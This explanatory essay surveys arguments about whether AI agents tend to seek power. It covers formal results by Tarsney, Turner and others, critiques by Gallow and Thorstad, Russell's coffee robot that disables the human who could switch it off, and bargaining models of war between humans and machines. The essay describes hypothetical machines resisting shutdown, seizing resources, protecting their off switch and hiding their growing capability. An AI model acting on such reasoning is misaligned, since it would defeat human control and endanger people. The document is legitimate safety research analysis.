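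But extra lotteries might not make an option more popular. In Tarsney's counterexample, an agent chooses between two branches. Going up gives A with probability 1/2, B with 1/3 and C with 1/6. Going down offers a choice of two lotteries. One swaps the probabilities of A and B, giving A 1/3, B 1/2 and C 1/6. The other gives A 1/6, B 2/3 and C 1/6. Going down therefore gives more power in this sense. But agents go up if they prefer A to B and down if they prefer B to A, so the two branches are equally likely. The extra lottery makes B even more probable, which benefits only agents that would have gone down anyway.

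**Permuted interiority** restores strict convergence. Suppose one position fixes the probabilities at 0.1 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.8 for C, while another lets the agent choose any probabilities that give C at most 0.15. Swapping A and C in the fixed lottery lowers C's probability to 0.1, which puts the lottery strictly inside the range of the freer position. Most agents prefer the freer position, but an agent that wants only C prefers the fixed lottery because it gives C a probability of 0.8 instead of at most 0.15.

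The proof compares the less powerful set with its swapped copy. An agent with a randomly drawn goal is equally likely to prefer either one. If it likes the copy at least as much as the original, it prefers the more powerful position, which contains the copy and has room to improve on it. Some other agents prefer the original so slightly that this room for improvement outweighs the difference. They choose the more powerful position too, so more than half of agents choose it overall.

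### When getting rich closes off an option

Tarsney acknowledges that real choices will rarely, if ever, satisfy inclusion or interiority, because most actions rule out some possibilities that other actions leave open. Even getting something useful takes time. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says that a billion dollars might help Gallow pursue many ends, but that Gallow isn't likely to try for it because the wealth isn't worth the time it would take.

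Suppose the monastery hardly ever accepts people who have been rich. A rich agent can still give A or B a probability of 0.8, but C stays at 0.1 whatever she does. None of the four relations now ranks being rich above being poor, because a poor agent has an option that a rich one can't match, however the outcomes are swapped.

Being rich is still better for at least two thirds of randomly drawn goals. The draw treats the three outcomes alike, so C is the sole favourite at most a third of the time, and any other agent can still get a favourite outcome with probability 0.8 if she is rich. Some agents who like C best would also rather be rich. If C has a utility of 1, A has 0.9 and B has 0, a rich agent scores 0.82 by aiming for A, while a poor one scores 0.725 by aiming for C. If each utility is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, about 76% of agents prefer to be rich.

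However, an agent who wants only C scores 0.1 if she is rich and 0.5 if she is poor. She loses 0.4 by getting rich, more than the 0.3 that an agent who wants only A would gain. Getting rich would be a serious mistake for her, even if 99% of possible agents would benefit from it.

An agent might also object to the pursuit itself, for example because it dislikes seeking power. Tarsney thinks that if such preferences are allowed, no goal is absolutely convergent, because a strong enough aversion could outweigh any advantage. But if an observer knows nothing about the agent's values, a dislike of seeking power is no more likely than a liking for it. Weak and strict convergence might therefore still hold, although Tarsney leaves the details for another paper.

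### Why no ranking covers every choice

The monastery example suggests that a better definition of power could rank more positions. Ideally, one number would measure the power of every position, and agents with randomly drawn goals would tend to choose the position with the higher number. Tarsney considers a natural candidate. It takes the highest probability with which the agent could bring about an outcome in each possible set of outcomes, and averages these probabilities over all the sets.

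Proposition 5 shows that any measure that compares every pair of positions, including this one, will get some choices wrong for some draws of goals, even if the draws meet all three conditions.

In the proof, an agent chooses between two kinds of control. Suppose there are ten outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine with a probability of 1/9 each. A boost lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 0.25, leaving the other nine with 1/12 each.

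| Agent | Utilities | Score with a veto | Score with a boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | Nine outcomes at 1, one at 0 | 1 | 0.917 |
| Hard to please | One outcome at 1, nine at 0 | 0.111 | 0.25 |

An easily pleased agent uses the veto to remove the only outcome it dislikes. A hard-to-please agent prefers the boost, because ruling out one of nine bad outcomes hardly helps. Drawing only easily pleased agents doesn't favour any particular outcome, since each of the ten is equally likely to be the bad one, and the same is true of drawing only hard-to-please agents. Both draws break one of the conditions by excluding other goals, but Tarsney can fix this by giving every other goal a tiny probability. Nearly all agents then choose the veto in the first case and the boost in the second.

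Ranking the veto higher will therefore be wrong about hard-to-please agents, and ranking the boost higher will be wrong about easily pleased ones. Ranking them equally also fails, because agents are not equally likely to choose the two options. Tarsney's averaging measure gives the boost about 0.583 and the veto 0.555, so it would mispredict the easily pleased agents.

To predict this choice, an observer would need some idea of how many outcomes an agent likes, but not which ones. That seriously limits attempts to predict a machine's behaviour without knowing its goals. The same problem affects predictions about resources. An agent that is content with almost anything has more use for things that protect it from disaster, such as a backup generator, while one that wants something very unlikely has more use for things that give it a chance of getting it. If the two cost the same, an observer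 can't predict from the convergence argument alone which an unknown agent will buy.

### Near-absolute power

The problem mostly disappears when an agent can get enough power. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for an agent that maximises expected utility, whether it is easy or hard to satisfy, because it can choose its favourite outcome.

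No real agent is likely to have absolute power, but nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly. Suppose that an agent can give any of the ten outcomes a probability of 0.99, with the remaining 0.01 spread evenly over the other nine. A hard-to-please agent gets an expected utility of 0.99, compared with 0.25 from the boost. An easily pleased agent gets about 0.999, so it still slightly prefers the veto, which gives it 1. On this scale, no agent could lose more than 0.01 by having near-absolute power instead of another position.

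An agent that would benefit from having power may still have reason not to seek it, because the attempt can fail. The person who could expect 0.60 while poor would accept up to a 40% risk of her worst outcome for a chance of absolute power. If she could already expect 0.95, she would accept no more than a 5% risk. Tarsney similarly concludes that absolute or near-absolute power will tempt most agents, unless their prospects without it are already very good or seeking it has serious drawbacks.

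The result is therefore most useful for predicting machines that have a good chance of taking over almost completely. Tarsney contrasts these with machines in a world much like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for anything close to absolute power. In such a world, seeking power is usually risky and can rule out things that an agent might want, such as a quiet private life. Convergence may then reveal little about what an agent will do. (Whether one agent's power comes at the expense of others is a separate question.)

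### Birthday candles

Gallow thinks that some versions of the claim that power is useful are true only because of how people define "power". If power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without drawbacks, then more of it is bound to be useful. But birthday candles or the ability to dance the Macarena would also be useful if they had no drawbacks, and that is no reason to expect superintelligent machines to pursue them. Thorstad has a similar complaint about Turner and colleagues' theorems. If having power just means being in a better position to achieve one's goals, it isn't surprising that agents would seek it.

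Tarsney concedes that Propositions 1 and 2 are elementary but denies that they are tautologies. Gallow's example defines power relative to an agent's own ends, so nobody can tell what would give a machine power without knowing what it wants. Tarsney's definitions refer only to the available lotteries, so an observer can apply them first and then predict the choice.

Tarsney also gives two reasons to find the results interesting. One is that they have implications for risk. If a position gives more power in the sense of interiority, any agent that isn't indifferent to everything will accept some chance of a bad outcome to reach it. The other is that they explain several convergent goals at once:

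- **Survival.** A dead agent has only one lottery, which is whatever happens without it. If it were alive, it could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it would have other options as well.
- **Information.** An agent that learns something for free can always ignore it and act as it would have done anyway. Learning therefore never takes away any of its lotteries. This is closely related to a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1966, that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility.
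- **Resources.** Money, energy and computing power may extend an agent's range of lotteries in every direction. Tarsney describes this connection as more tenuous, because it takes a good deal of idealisation to suppose that a resource helps with every possible end.

The distinction between inclusion and interiority partly answers Gallow. A free box of candles gives an agent a few new options, so by Proposition 1 a randomly drawn agent is more likely to take it than not. This supports the complaint, because if even candles are strictly convergent, strict convergence can't be much reason for alarm. But candles don't extend an agent's options in every direction. Most agents would have no use for them and wouldn't run any risk to get them. Money might be different, because it could help someone sail, found a school or do many other things. If so, Proposition 2 applies to money but not to candles.

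The proofs don't establish that money really works like this, which is an empirical question. Gallow points out that even having more options can have drawbacks. A longer menu takes longer to read, and people may resent someone who has more choices than they do. If someone becomes rich and loses a friend to envy, she may no longer be able to have the life she could have had when she was poor. Her new options then don't include all of her old ones, so Propositions 1 and 2 don't apply.

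Tarsney's defence is that idealised results can still be useful. Theorems about free information and infinitely repeated games help people understand real cases, even though information is almost never completely free and nobody plays a game infinitely many times. This is reasonable when the agent loses little compared with what it gains. A data centre that gets twice as much electricity at the same price can do nearly everything it could do before and a great deal more, so the idealisation is a good approximation for almost any goal that takes computing power. It doesn't work well for the person who wants to enter the monastery, because money takes away the only option she cares about.

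## Does a fact about most possible goals predict an actual agent?

Even if more electricity would help with 90% of possible goals, it doesn't follow that the next machine an engineer builds has a 90% chance of seeking more electricity. Engineers don't choose goals at random, and we can't learn where a machine's goal will come from by counting possible goals.

### What a count of goals measures

Working out what share of possible goals favours an action requires choosing a way to sample those goals. This choice can change the answer even if the sampling method favours no outcome, as in the example of the veto and the boost.

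The share of possible goals that favour staying on depends on how the outcomes are divided, even when the robot and its surroundings stay the same. Suppose a robot in a house can switch itself off, or stay on and go to either the kitchen or the hall. If we draw a utility for each of these three outcomes at random from the same distribution, two thirds of goals favour staying on. If we divide the kitchen into ten floor tiles and count each as an outcome, there are twelve outcomes and the share rises to eleven twelfths. If we list only "on" and "off", it is a half.

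A draw that favours no outcome also represents knowing nothing about what the agent wants, and people who build machines usually know something about that. Suppose a company builds half of its robots to value being off most, and gives the other half goals drawn at random from the original three outcomes. Being off is then best for two thirds of its robots, although it is best for only a third of possible goals.

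### Two rooms and an off switch

The best-known theorems about most goals come from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper uses a Markov decision process in which each state has a fixed reward. The list of rewards, called a reward function, represents the agent's final goal.

Their main example is easiest to picture as a robot in a hallway with three choices:

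- It can shut down, which is permanent.
- It can enter a room on the right with two corners. It can stay in either corner or move between them.
- It can enter a room on the left, which also has two corners. It can stay in one of them, but has to leave the other after a single step.

The robot can't come back out of either room.

To measure the power of a state, Turner and colleagues draw a reward function at random, work out how much reward the best plan from that state would collect, and average the results over all draws. In symbols:

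POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

R(*s*) is the reward in state *s*, and V\*(*s*, γ) is the total reward from the best plan starting there. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the agent cares about later rewards. If γ is 0.9, a reward counts for 10% less for each step the agent has to wait. Subtracting R(*s*) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't change. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

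Suppose each reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A robot that has shut down gets the same reward forever, so the shutdown state has a power of 0.5. A robot in a right-hand corner can choose the better of two rewards, which is 0.67 on average. In the left-hand corner where the robot can stay, power is about 0.59 if γ is 0.9, because the robot can visit the other corner only every second step.

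These numbers depend on how the rewards are drawn. If only the shutdown state ever has a reward, no other state has more power. To avoid relying on one way of drawing rewards, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its reward values among the states. They then count how many of these relabelled versions make each action best.

Suppose a robot cares only about its long-run average reward, and shutting down is best because the shutdown state has the highest reward. Swapping that reward with the reward of either of the two right-hand corners makes going right best, so each goal that favours shutdown produces two different goals that favour going right. Among all the versions of a goal made by rearranging its rewards, at least twice as many therefore favour going right as favour shutting down. With rewards drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1,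 about 47% of these robots go right, 29% go left and 24% shut down.

### What the theorems prove about power and resources

The general theorems compare the sets of futures an agent could bring about, where a future is a record of how often the agent would visit each state. If the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much power under most relabellings. This is close to what Tarsney calls permuted inclusion. Under some further conditions, an action that leads to more futures is also more likely to be optimal.

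Turner and colleagues study agents that maximise their long-run average reward. They prove that, for any state such an agent could stay in forever, most relabellings of a reward function favour ending up somewhere else. Shutdown is usually such a state. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player about to meet a ghost could die immediately or go on to reach thousands of other final states. Most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score.

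An example in an appendix shows that the link between power and optimal choice is not true by definition. One road leads to a junction from which an agent can reach any of three destinations. Another road is a shorter way to two of them. If rewards are drawn uniformly, the first road gives more power, 0.75 compared with 0.67, but it is the best choice for only a third of goals, because the second road is a shorter way to the best destination for the rest.

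These results all assume a perfect planner in a finite world that it can fully observe. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that perfect planning isn't necessary. The agent instead needs to be "retargetable", meaning that changing its goal can redirect its choice. Suppose the robot picks at random among all the places where it could stay with a reward above 0.7. If shutdown is one of these places, swapping its reward with that of a right-hand corner puts the corner on the list instead. Across all relabellings, this robot still goes to a right-hand corner twice as often as it shuts down.

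None of this proves that agents will gather resources. Turner and colleagues extrapolate from the results about shutdown to "conjecture" that agents who care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They add that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower other agents, and that their theorems don't prove that superintelligent machines would seek power.

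The gap matters because shutdown is an unusually simple case: it leaves the agent with one possible future, and almost any alternative leaves it with more. To apply the same reasoning to a second battery, we would have to show that an agent with two batteries has all the options it had with one, or a relabelled copy of those options. That could be false if fetching the second battery takes time or makes an enemy.

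### Gallow's random desires

Gallow also starts with randomly drawn goals, but finds much less convergence. The paper imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia who always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Sia's desires assign a number to each "world", which is a complete way that things could turn out, including everything Sia does. The draw meets three conditions:

- Nobody expects Sia to value any one world more than any other.
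- Sia is as likely to value a world more than average as to value it less than average by the same amount.
- Learning how much Sia values one world reveals nothing about how much she values the others.

Gallow proves that if these conditions hold, Sia is equally likely to prefer either option in a one-off choice between any two, such as building a power station and counting sand. But Gallow finds three biases when there are more than two options or when one choice leads to others.

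Sia is more likely to choose an option that leaves less to chance. Suppose the first of three options leads to a certain outcome, the second is a coin toss between two outcomes, and the third has four equally likely outcomes. If the utilities of outcomes follow a bell curve, Sia chooses the first option about 38% of the time, the second 33% and the third 29%. An uncertain option averages good and bad outcomes, so its expected utility is less likely to be extreme. The option with the certain outcome is therefore more likely to be the best of the three, and also the worst.

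Suppose someone offers Sia a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. The first prize is the best of the ten only 10% of the time, so 90% of the time she keeps her choices open by waiting.

Suppose Sia can either keep her present desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. Even if she cares whether her desires change, two of the three possible results involve keeping them. If she is equally likely to favour any of the three, she keeps her desires two thirds of the time.

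The last bias supports one item on Bostrom's list of convergent goals, which is preserving one's current goals. Gallow argues that none of the biases reliably favours survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or more resources. For example, an agent can't easily predict what it will do once it is smarter, so enhancing itself may leave more to chance.

Keeping choices open is also different from staying alive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Many more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so Sia will probably choose roulette.

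Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't pick either. Similarly, a small bias towards plans that harm people would not make such a plan probable.

### What the model leaves out

The Russian roulette result depends heavily on the assumption that Sia's values for different worlds are unrelated. She treats surviving one round and surviving two as completely different outcomes, and is as likely to love one and hate the other as to like both. An agent that cared only about what it could do afterwards would see little difference between them and wouldn't risk its life to play another round.

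In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that the decisions Gallow models include nothing like a chance to improve one's later position, which the reader took to be the whole point of instrumental convergence. The reader compared two plans for changing the world over a million steps. One plan makes a million small changes, while the other starts by improving technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. A randomly drawn agent may be equally likely to prefer either plan, but nearly every agent's best plan, out of all the plans available, could still start with improving technology.

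This point about comparing plans is correct, and Gallow's example of the ten prizes illustrates it. Sia is as likely to prefer the first prize as the seventh, but her best plan starts with waiting nine times out of ten.

Gallow replied that the aim was to prove results about every decision, not to model a particular one, and that the paper extends the results to series of choices. In the reader's example, two biases have opposite effects. There may be more plans that start by gaining power, but those plans may also leave more to chance. Gallow didn't know which bias would be stronger. The reader then suggested removing both by making everything predictable and keeping the number of available actions the same.

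Whether technology is still attractive then depends on what the random goals are about. Suppose an agent has 1,000 plans that start with better technology and 1,000 that don't. The plans with technology lead to 1,000 different final states, while the others lead to only ten, because small changes often cancel out. If the agent cares only about the final state, and the two sets of states don't overlap, its favourite is one of the 1,000 about 99% of the time. If it has a separate, unrelated value for every complete history, its favourite history is equally likely to come from either kind of plan.

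Even Gallow's draw can favour resources when they give an agent more control. Suppose the person choosing between sailing, founding a school and entering a monastery has a 0.5 probability of achieving her choice if she is poor and 0.8 if she is rich. Suppose also that sailing while rich and sailing while poor are different worlds with unrelated values, and likewise for the other outcomes. If her values for each world follow the same bell curve, she still prefers to be rich about two thirds of the time, instead of almost always. Gallow's results therefore show that a bias towards resources doesn't follow from rationality and random desires alone, but they don't rule out such a bias in a particular decision.

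### Dreamland

Thorstad asks what would happen if designers replaced the shutdown state in the two-room example with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep. An agent that enters Dreamland can move from any of these states to any other, but it can never leave.

If Dreamland is large enough, its possible futures include a copy of those available in either room. Turner and colleagues' theorem then implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for most goals. With 100 dream states and evenly drawn rewards, about 97% of agents that care about their long-run average reward would go there.

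Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive answers. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, which gives designers an easy way to make them harmless. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep are much alike and wouldn't be tempted. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second answer, but it means the number of available states doesn't determine what the agent will do. If all 100 dream states have the same reward, the share of agents that enter falls from 97% to 24%, the same as for shutdown.

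The second answer is more plausible. A machine that wants paperclips gets none in Dreamland. But it avoids both Dreamland and shutdown because of what it values. The example therefore doesn't give designers a practical way to control a paperclip maker, though it does show that they can't use the theorem to tell whether they have built one.

### Would relabelled values have been likely?

Thorstad's other main objection is about the relabelling itself. Take the following agent in the two-room example:

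| State | Value |
|---|---|
| Shutdown | 3 |
| Hallway | 0 |
| Left room: entrance and two corners | 0, 2, 2 |
| Right room: entrance and two corners | 0, 1, 1 |

The agent's values, written as a list, are (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1). In the long run, it does best by shutting down. If you swap the 3 with the last 1, you get (1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 3), and the agent should go right. If you instead swap the 3 with the first 2, it should go left. Across all relabellings, the 3 is in the shutdown state only one time in eight.

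But the original agent still shuts down, because it acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. Relabelling can help predict its behaviour only if the agent could easily have had the rearranged values instead.

Thorstad illustrates this with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a person who would rather rob her, but it isn't plausible that Thorstad could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 raises the share of relabellings that favour a crime from a half to three quarters, but it puts the old lady in no more danger.

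The same could be true of a machine that is good at learning what people value and has reasonable, though imperfect, training. Whether real training is that reliable is an empirical question. The objection shows that the number of bad alternatives is poor evidence that machines will turn out badly, though it doesn't show that they will turn out well.

### Goals that fit the training

One way to answer Thorstad is to count only the goals that training could have produced. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the "training-compatible goal set" as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Training rules out many goals but usually leaves more than one.

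In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. The goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end therefore both fitted the training perfectly. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar apply the relabelling argument to states that the agent never visited in training. Training doesn't restrict the rewards for these states, so any rearrangement of those rewards is still compatible with training.

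Suppose engineers train a robot in one building and then move it to another, where it can shut down or go to any of nine rooms and stay there indefinitely. It receives the reward for shutting down once and a room's reward at every step it spends there. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, staying in a room is worth ten times its reward. The robot therefore shuts down only if the reward for shutting down is more than ten times every room's reward, for example 50 when no room's reward exceeds 4.

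Swapping the 50 with the reward of one of the rooms makes that room worth 500 and shutting down worth at most 4, so the robot stays on. The same swap works for each of the nine rooms and produces a different goal each time. For every compatible goal that favours shutting down, there are at least nine that don't. In general, with *n* such rooms, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

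This improves on the original theorem because it takes account of what the agent learned. But Krakovna and Kramar state several simplifying assumptions, and two of them leave much of Thorstad's objection standing:

- **The new situation is completely new.** The agent can't reach any state that it visited in training. If engineers had trained the robot to shut down on request in the same nine rooms, they would have ruled out many of the goals in the count.
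- **Training picks at random among the goals that fit.** This is the assumption that Thorstad questions, now applied to a smaller set.

CoinRun is evidence that training does not pick completely at random from the goals compatible with it. Those goals include ones that reward arbitrary states never seen in training, such as standing next to a particular wall once the coin has moved. If training had picked one of these at random, the agent would have had no particular reason to run to the end. It ran there because it had carried over a simple but unintended pattern from training. The example therefore supports the worry that machines will learn unintended goals, but it does not support predicting which goals they will learn by counting the possible ones.

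The model also assumes that rewards can't be negative, which excludes a robot that would rather be off than in any of the rooms. And it assumes that the agent learns a goal at all.

### A share of goals is not a probability

Alexander Turner, who led the work on the original theorems, later sharply criticized this use of them. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* ("x-risk" means existential risk), Turner (2024) jokes that he is an expert on "irrelevant counting arguments" because he wrote two papers of them.

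The essay mainly criticizes a related argument about AI systems trained on large amounts of text and then on people's ratings of their answers. According to this argument, such a system will probably end up secretly planning to gain power, because more goals would lead it to do so than not. Turner thinks counting goals this way provides almost no evidence for that conclusion. Reward is a tool for adjusting a system during training, and the system may not come to want it. A theorem about most reward functions therefore does not automatically apply to the goals that training produces.

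Turner borrows an example about arithmetic to show how treating a share of possibilities as a probability can go wrong. Researchers trained a neural network to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using 992 problems out of a possible 100 million. The number of ways to answer all 100 million problems while getting those 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of these ways get nearly every other problem wrong. Someone who relied on that share would be virtually certain that the network could not learn to add, but it answered new problems correctly.

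Turner argues that counting possibilities can't replace knowing how training selects among them, but doesn't conclude that AI is safe. The argument doesn't cover systems that developers deliberately train to act as autonomous agents, and Turner warns about people giving such agents large projects.

The probability that a trained system will have a certain kind of goal is the sum of the probabilities that training produces each goal of that kind. The common mistake is to use the share of possible goals that are of that kind instead. Suppose nine out of ten possible goals favour avoiding shutdown. If training is equally likely to produce each of the ten, there is a 90% chance that the system's goal will favour avoiding shutdown. If training produces the tenth goal 95% of the time, the chance is only 5%. The mistake can also make a risk seem too small. Hardly any possible goals are about paperclips,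 but an engineer who wanted a paperclip maker could still build one.

Counting goals can still show how far training has to narrow the possibilities. If only one goal in a thousand leads a machine to accept shutdown, training has to narrow them by a factor of a thousand, about as much as the answers to ten yes-or-no questions could. The addition network shows that training can narrow them much further. But the researchers could safely check its sums on new problems, and it is much harder to check what a machine would do if it had a real chance to prevent its own shutdown.

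## What other agents add to the argument

Suppose training produces a machine that has a use for more electricity. It could put solar panels on an empty roof, buy power from a utility, or divert a hospital's power supply to itself. Which of these plans is best depends on how other agents would respond.

### Rivals, holders and threats

Other agents can matter to the machine in three ways. A **rival** wants the same electricity, like a second data centre that bids for it. A **holder** already has the electricity, like the utility company. A **threat** can stop the machine, like an engineer who may not want the electricity but can switch the machine off.

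The machine has reason to respond differently to each role. It could outbid a rival or agree to share, and it could pay a holder or steal from it. It could reassure the engineer, hide from her or disable her. Humanity has all three roles, because people use electricity, own the power stations and can switch machines off.

Thomas Hobbes gave an early version of this argument in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), which is about people living without a government. Competition makes them attack each other for gain, because two people become enemies when they want something they can't both have. "Diffidence", which then meant distrust, makes them attack for safety. Someone content with what she has may still strike first, because she can't tell which of her neighbours are content too.

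Hobbes assumed that people are roughly equal in strength, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others. Machines and people may not be roughly equal, and much of the disagreement about the third question comes from different assumptions about their relative strength.

### The coffee robot and the off switch

In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell describes a small Markov decision process in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell points out that the best plan includes pressing the button, however unlikely the human is to interfere. (Russell and LeCun also disagreed about whether a machine would need a drive to dominate before it did such a thing.)

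Suppose there is a 1% chance that the human will switch the robot off, and nothing else can go wrong. The robot succeeds with probability 0.99 if it leaves the human alone, and with certainty if it presses the button. It values only coffee, so it presses the button.

Tony Zador, a neuroscientist who co-wrote the article that started the debate, questioned whether this would be the best plan. Unless the robot is omnipotent, attacking people is risky because they might retaliate. They might also build "protector robots" at least as well armed as the coffee robot.

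Suppose an attempt to disable the human fails 5% of the time, and the human then always switches the robot off. The attempt gives the robot a 95% chance of delivering the coffee, so the robot does better by leaving the human alone. If the attempt fails only 0.1% of the time, the robot's chance is 99.9% and it should make the attempt. In general, the robot should disable the human only if the attempt is less likely to fail than the human is to switch the robot off.

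Russell replied that pressing the button is still the best plan in the problem as he defined it. That is correct, but Zador's point was that few real situations are like Russell's problem.

Making the robot more capable could reduce its failure rate from 5% to 0.1% without changing its goal, so a risk of retaliation that deters a weak robot may not deter a strong one. But a more capable robot might also be harder to switch off. If the human's chance of stopping it falls to 0.01%, the robot has a 99.99% chance of success if it leaves her alone, compared with 99.9% if it acts against her. In this example, the human is in most danger when she can still stop the robot but can't defend herself against it.

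The timing of retaliation also matters. Protector robots that arrive an hour after the coffee can't deter a robot whose only goal is to deliver it. They could still deter a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, because the machine would lose all the paperclips it could have made later. Its open-ended goal gives it more reason to take resources, but also more to lose from a failed attack.

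Zador also suggested that an omnipotent robot could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. An ordinary robot might use a locked cover. If the cover fails to protect the switch only 0.05% of the time, the robot succeeds with probability 0.9995, compared with 0.999 if it disables the human. Russell answered that designers also want to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off. The example therefore supports the prediction that a robot will protect its off switch more strongly than it supports the prediction that the robot will kill.

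A slight concern for the human could also change the result. Disabling her raises the robot's chance of getting the coffee from 0.99 to 0.999, a gain of 0.009. If the robot values not harming her more than about 1% as much as it values the coffee, it should leave her alone.

### When is power rivalrous?

The human and the robot are in conflict even though they don't want the same resource. The robot wants to be sure of delivering the coffee, and it can't be sure while the human can stop it.

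Power doesn't always work this way. Tarsney imagines a group ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza, since each could get any combination of toppings with certainty.

Now suppose one of them insists on anchovies and another insists on having none. They can't both have absolute power, because each can be sure of getting the pizza it wants only if the other can't prevent it. Tarsney thinks power is probably at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. But he leaves open exactly when an agent that seeks power has reason to disempower others, and says a formal investigation of this would be valuable.

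People sharing a pizza would have no conflict over it if they each ordered their own. Similarly, a machine that calculates digits of pi in its own building, with its own solar panels, might not need control over anything people care about. But if people can cut its cables, it may seek enough power over them to prevent this. An agent can therefore come into conflict with others while protecting something that nobody else wants.

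In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) make a related distinction between having a robust plan and controlling resources that matter to humanity. Suppose two people are taking a bus to the airport, and only one of them has enough money for a taxi if the bus breaks down. Her plan is more robust, but her taxi money doesn't make the other passenger's plan worse.

Levinstein and Rushing expect an AI with goals to look for robust plans, but they don't think it would necessarily try to control resources that people depend on. An AI without a body might want people around to trade with, because they can do physical work. It might be more aggressive if it saw people as a threat to its survival, or if it needed large quantities of a raw material that people also needed. They personally estimate a 25% chance that an advanced AI would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's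 existence.

### Fighting and bargaining

Two agents that want the same resource can divide it instead of fighting over it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that under very broad conditions some division exists that both sides would prefer to war, because war is costly and avoiding it leaves them more to share.

Suppose two sides want 100 units of a resource. The stronger side has a 70% chance of winning all of it in a war, and each side would lose 20 units by fighting. The stronger side can expect 70 − 20 = 50 units from war, and the weaker side 30 − 20 = 10. Any division that gives the stronger side between 50 and 90 units is therefore better for both than fighting. For example, a 60–40 split gives the stronger side 10 more units than it could expect from war, and the weaker side 30 more.

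| Stronger side's chance of winning | Cost to each side | Stronger side expects from war | Weaker side expects from war | Stronger side's share in a bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | 50 | 10 | 50 to 90 |
| 99% | 1 | 98 | 0 | 98 to 100 |

The range of possible bargains is as wide as the two sides' combined losses from war, so it shrinks from 40 units to 2 when those losses become small. A machine certain to win without losses would have no reason to accept less than all 100 units.

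Even when a bargain is possible, it may leave the weaker side with very little. In the second row of the table, people would get at most 2 units, and they would have no reason to refuse a tiny fraction of one unit, since they can expect to gain nothing from a war. People who argue from abundance point out that 2 per cent of the solar system would be plenty for humanity, but the model doesn't require the machine to offer that much.

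The weaker side can improve its position by making war more damaging to the stronger side. Retreating armies have burned their own crops so that the enemy couldn't use them. If people could credibly threaten to destroy enough equipment to raise the machine's losses from war from 1 unit to 10, the machine would expect only 89 units from war and might accept a bargain that left people with as many as 11.

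### Why bargaining can fail

If there is always a better alternative to war, it's puzzling that wars happen. Fearon gives two main explanations for why rational sides might still fight. Each side may have private information about its strength and determination, and a reason to misrepresent it. Or the sides may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain.

Suppose war would again cost each side 20 units, but the sides disagree about who would win. One side thinks it has a 70% chance, so it wants at least 50 units. The other thinks its own chance is 80%, so it wants at least 60, and no division of 100 units can satisfy both.

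Goldstein (2025) argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that people and AIs would be especially likely to disagree in this way. Nobody can work out an AI's chance of winning a war from its score on a multiple-choice test, and there are no previous wars between people and AIs to learn from. Some people may also assume that machines will always obey, so they would put their own chance of winning at 100% and see no need to bargain.

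Even if both sides agree about the odds, they may have a **commitment problem**, meaning one of them can't credibly promise to keep a bargain that both would prefer to war. Goldstein thinks this is likely because AIs are getting more capable, so a bargain that suits an AI today may not suit it once it is stronger.

Suppose there are 100 units to divide this year and another 100 next year. People have a 70% chance of winning a war this year, but only a 10% chance next year. Each side would lose 10 units in a war, and whoever won this year would get everything in both years.

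- **If people fight now**, they can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 units.
- **If they wait**, they can get at most all 100 units this year. Next year the machine could expect 90 − 10 = 80 units from fighting, so it wouldn't settle for less than 80. That leaves people with at most 20, for a total of 120.

People therefore do better by attacking now. The machine would expect only 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 units from that war, so it would be willing to promise people all 100 units this year and 35 next year. People would then get 135 units and the machine 65, which is better for both than war. But next year the machine could get 80 units by fighting instead of the 65 it had promised to accept, so people have no reason to believe the promise.

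If the machine expects people to attack for this reason, it has an incentive to attack first. It also has an incentive to hide how quickly it is improving, and hiding this makes disagreement about the odds more likely.

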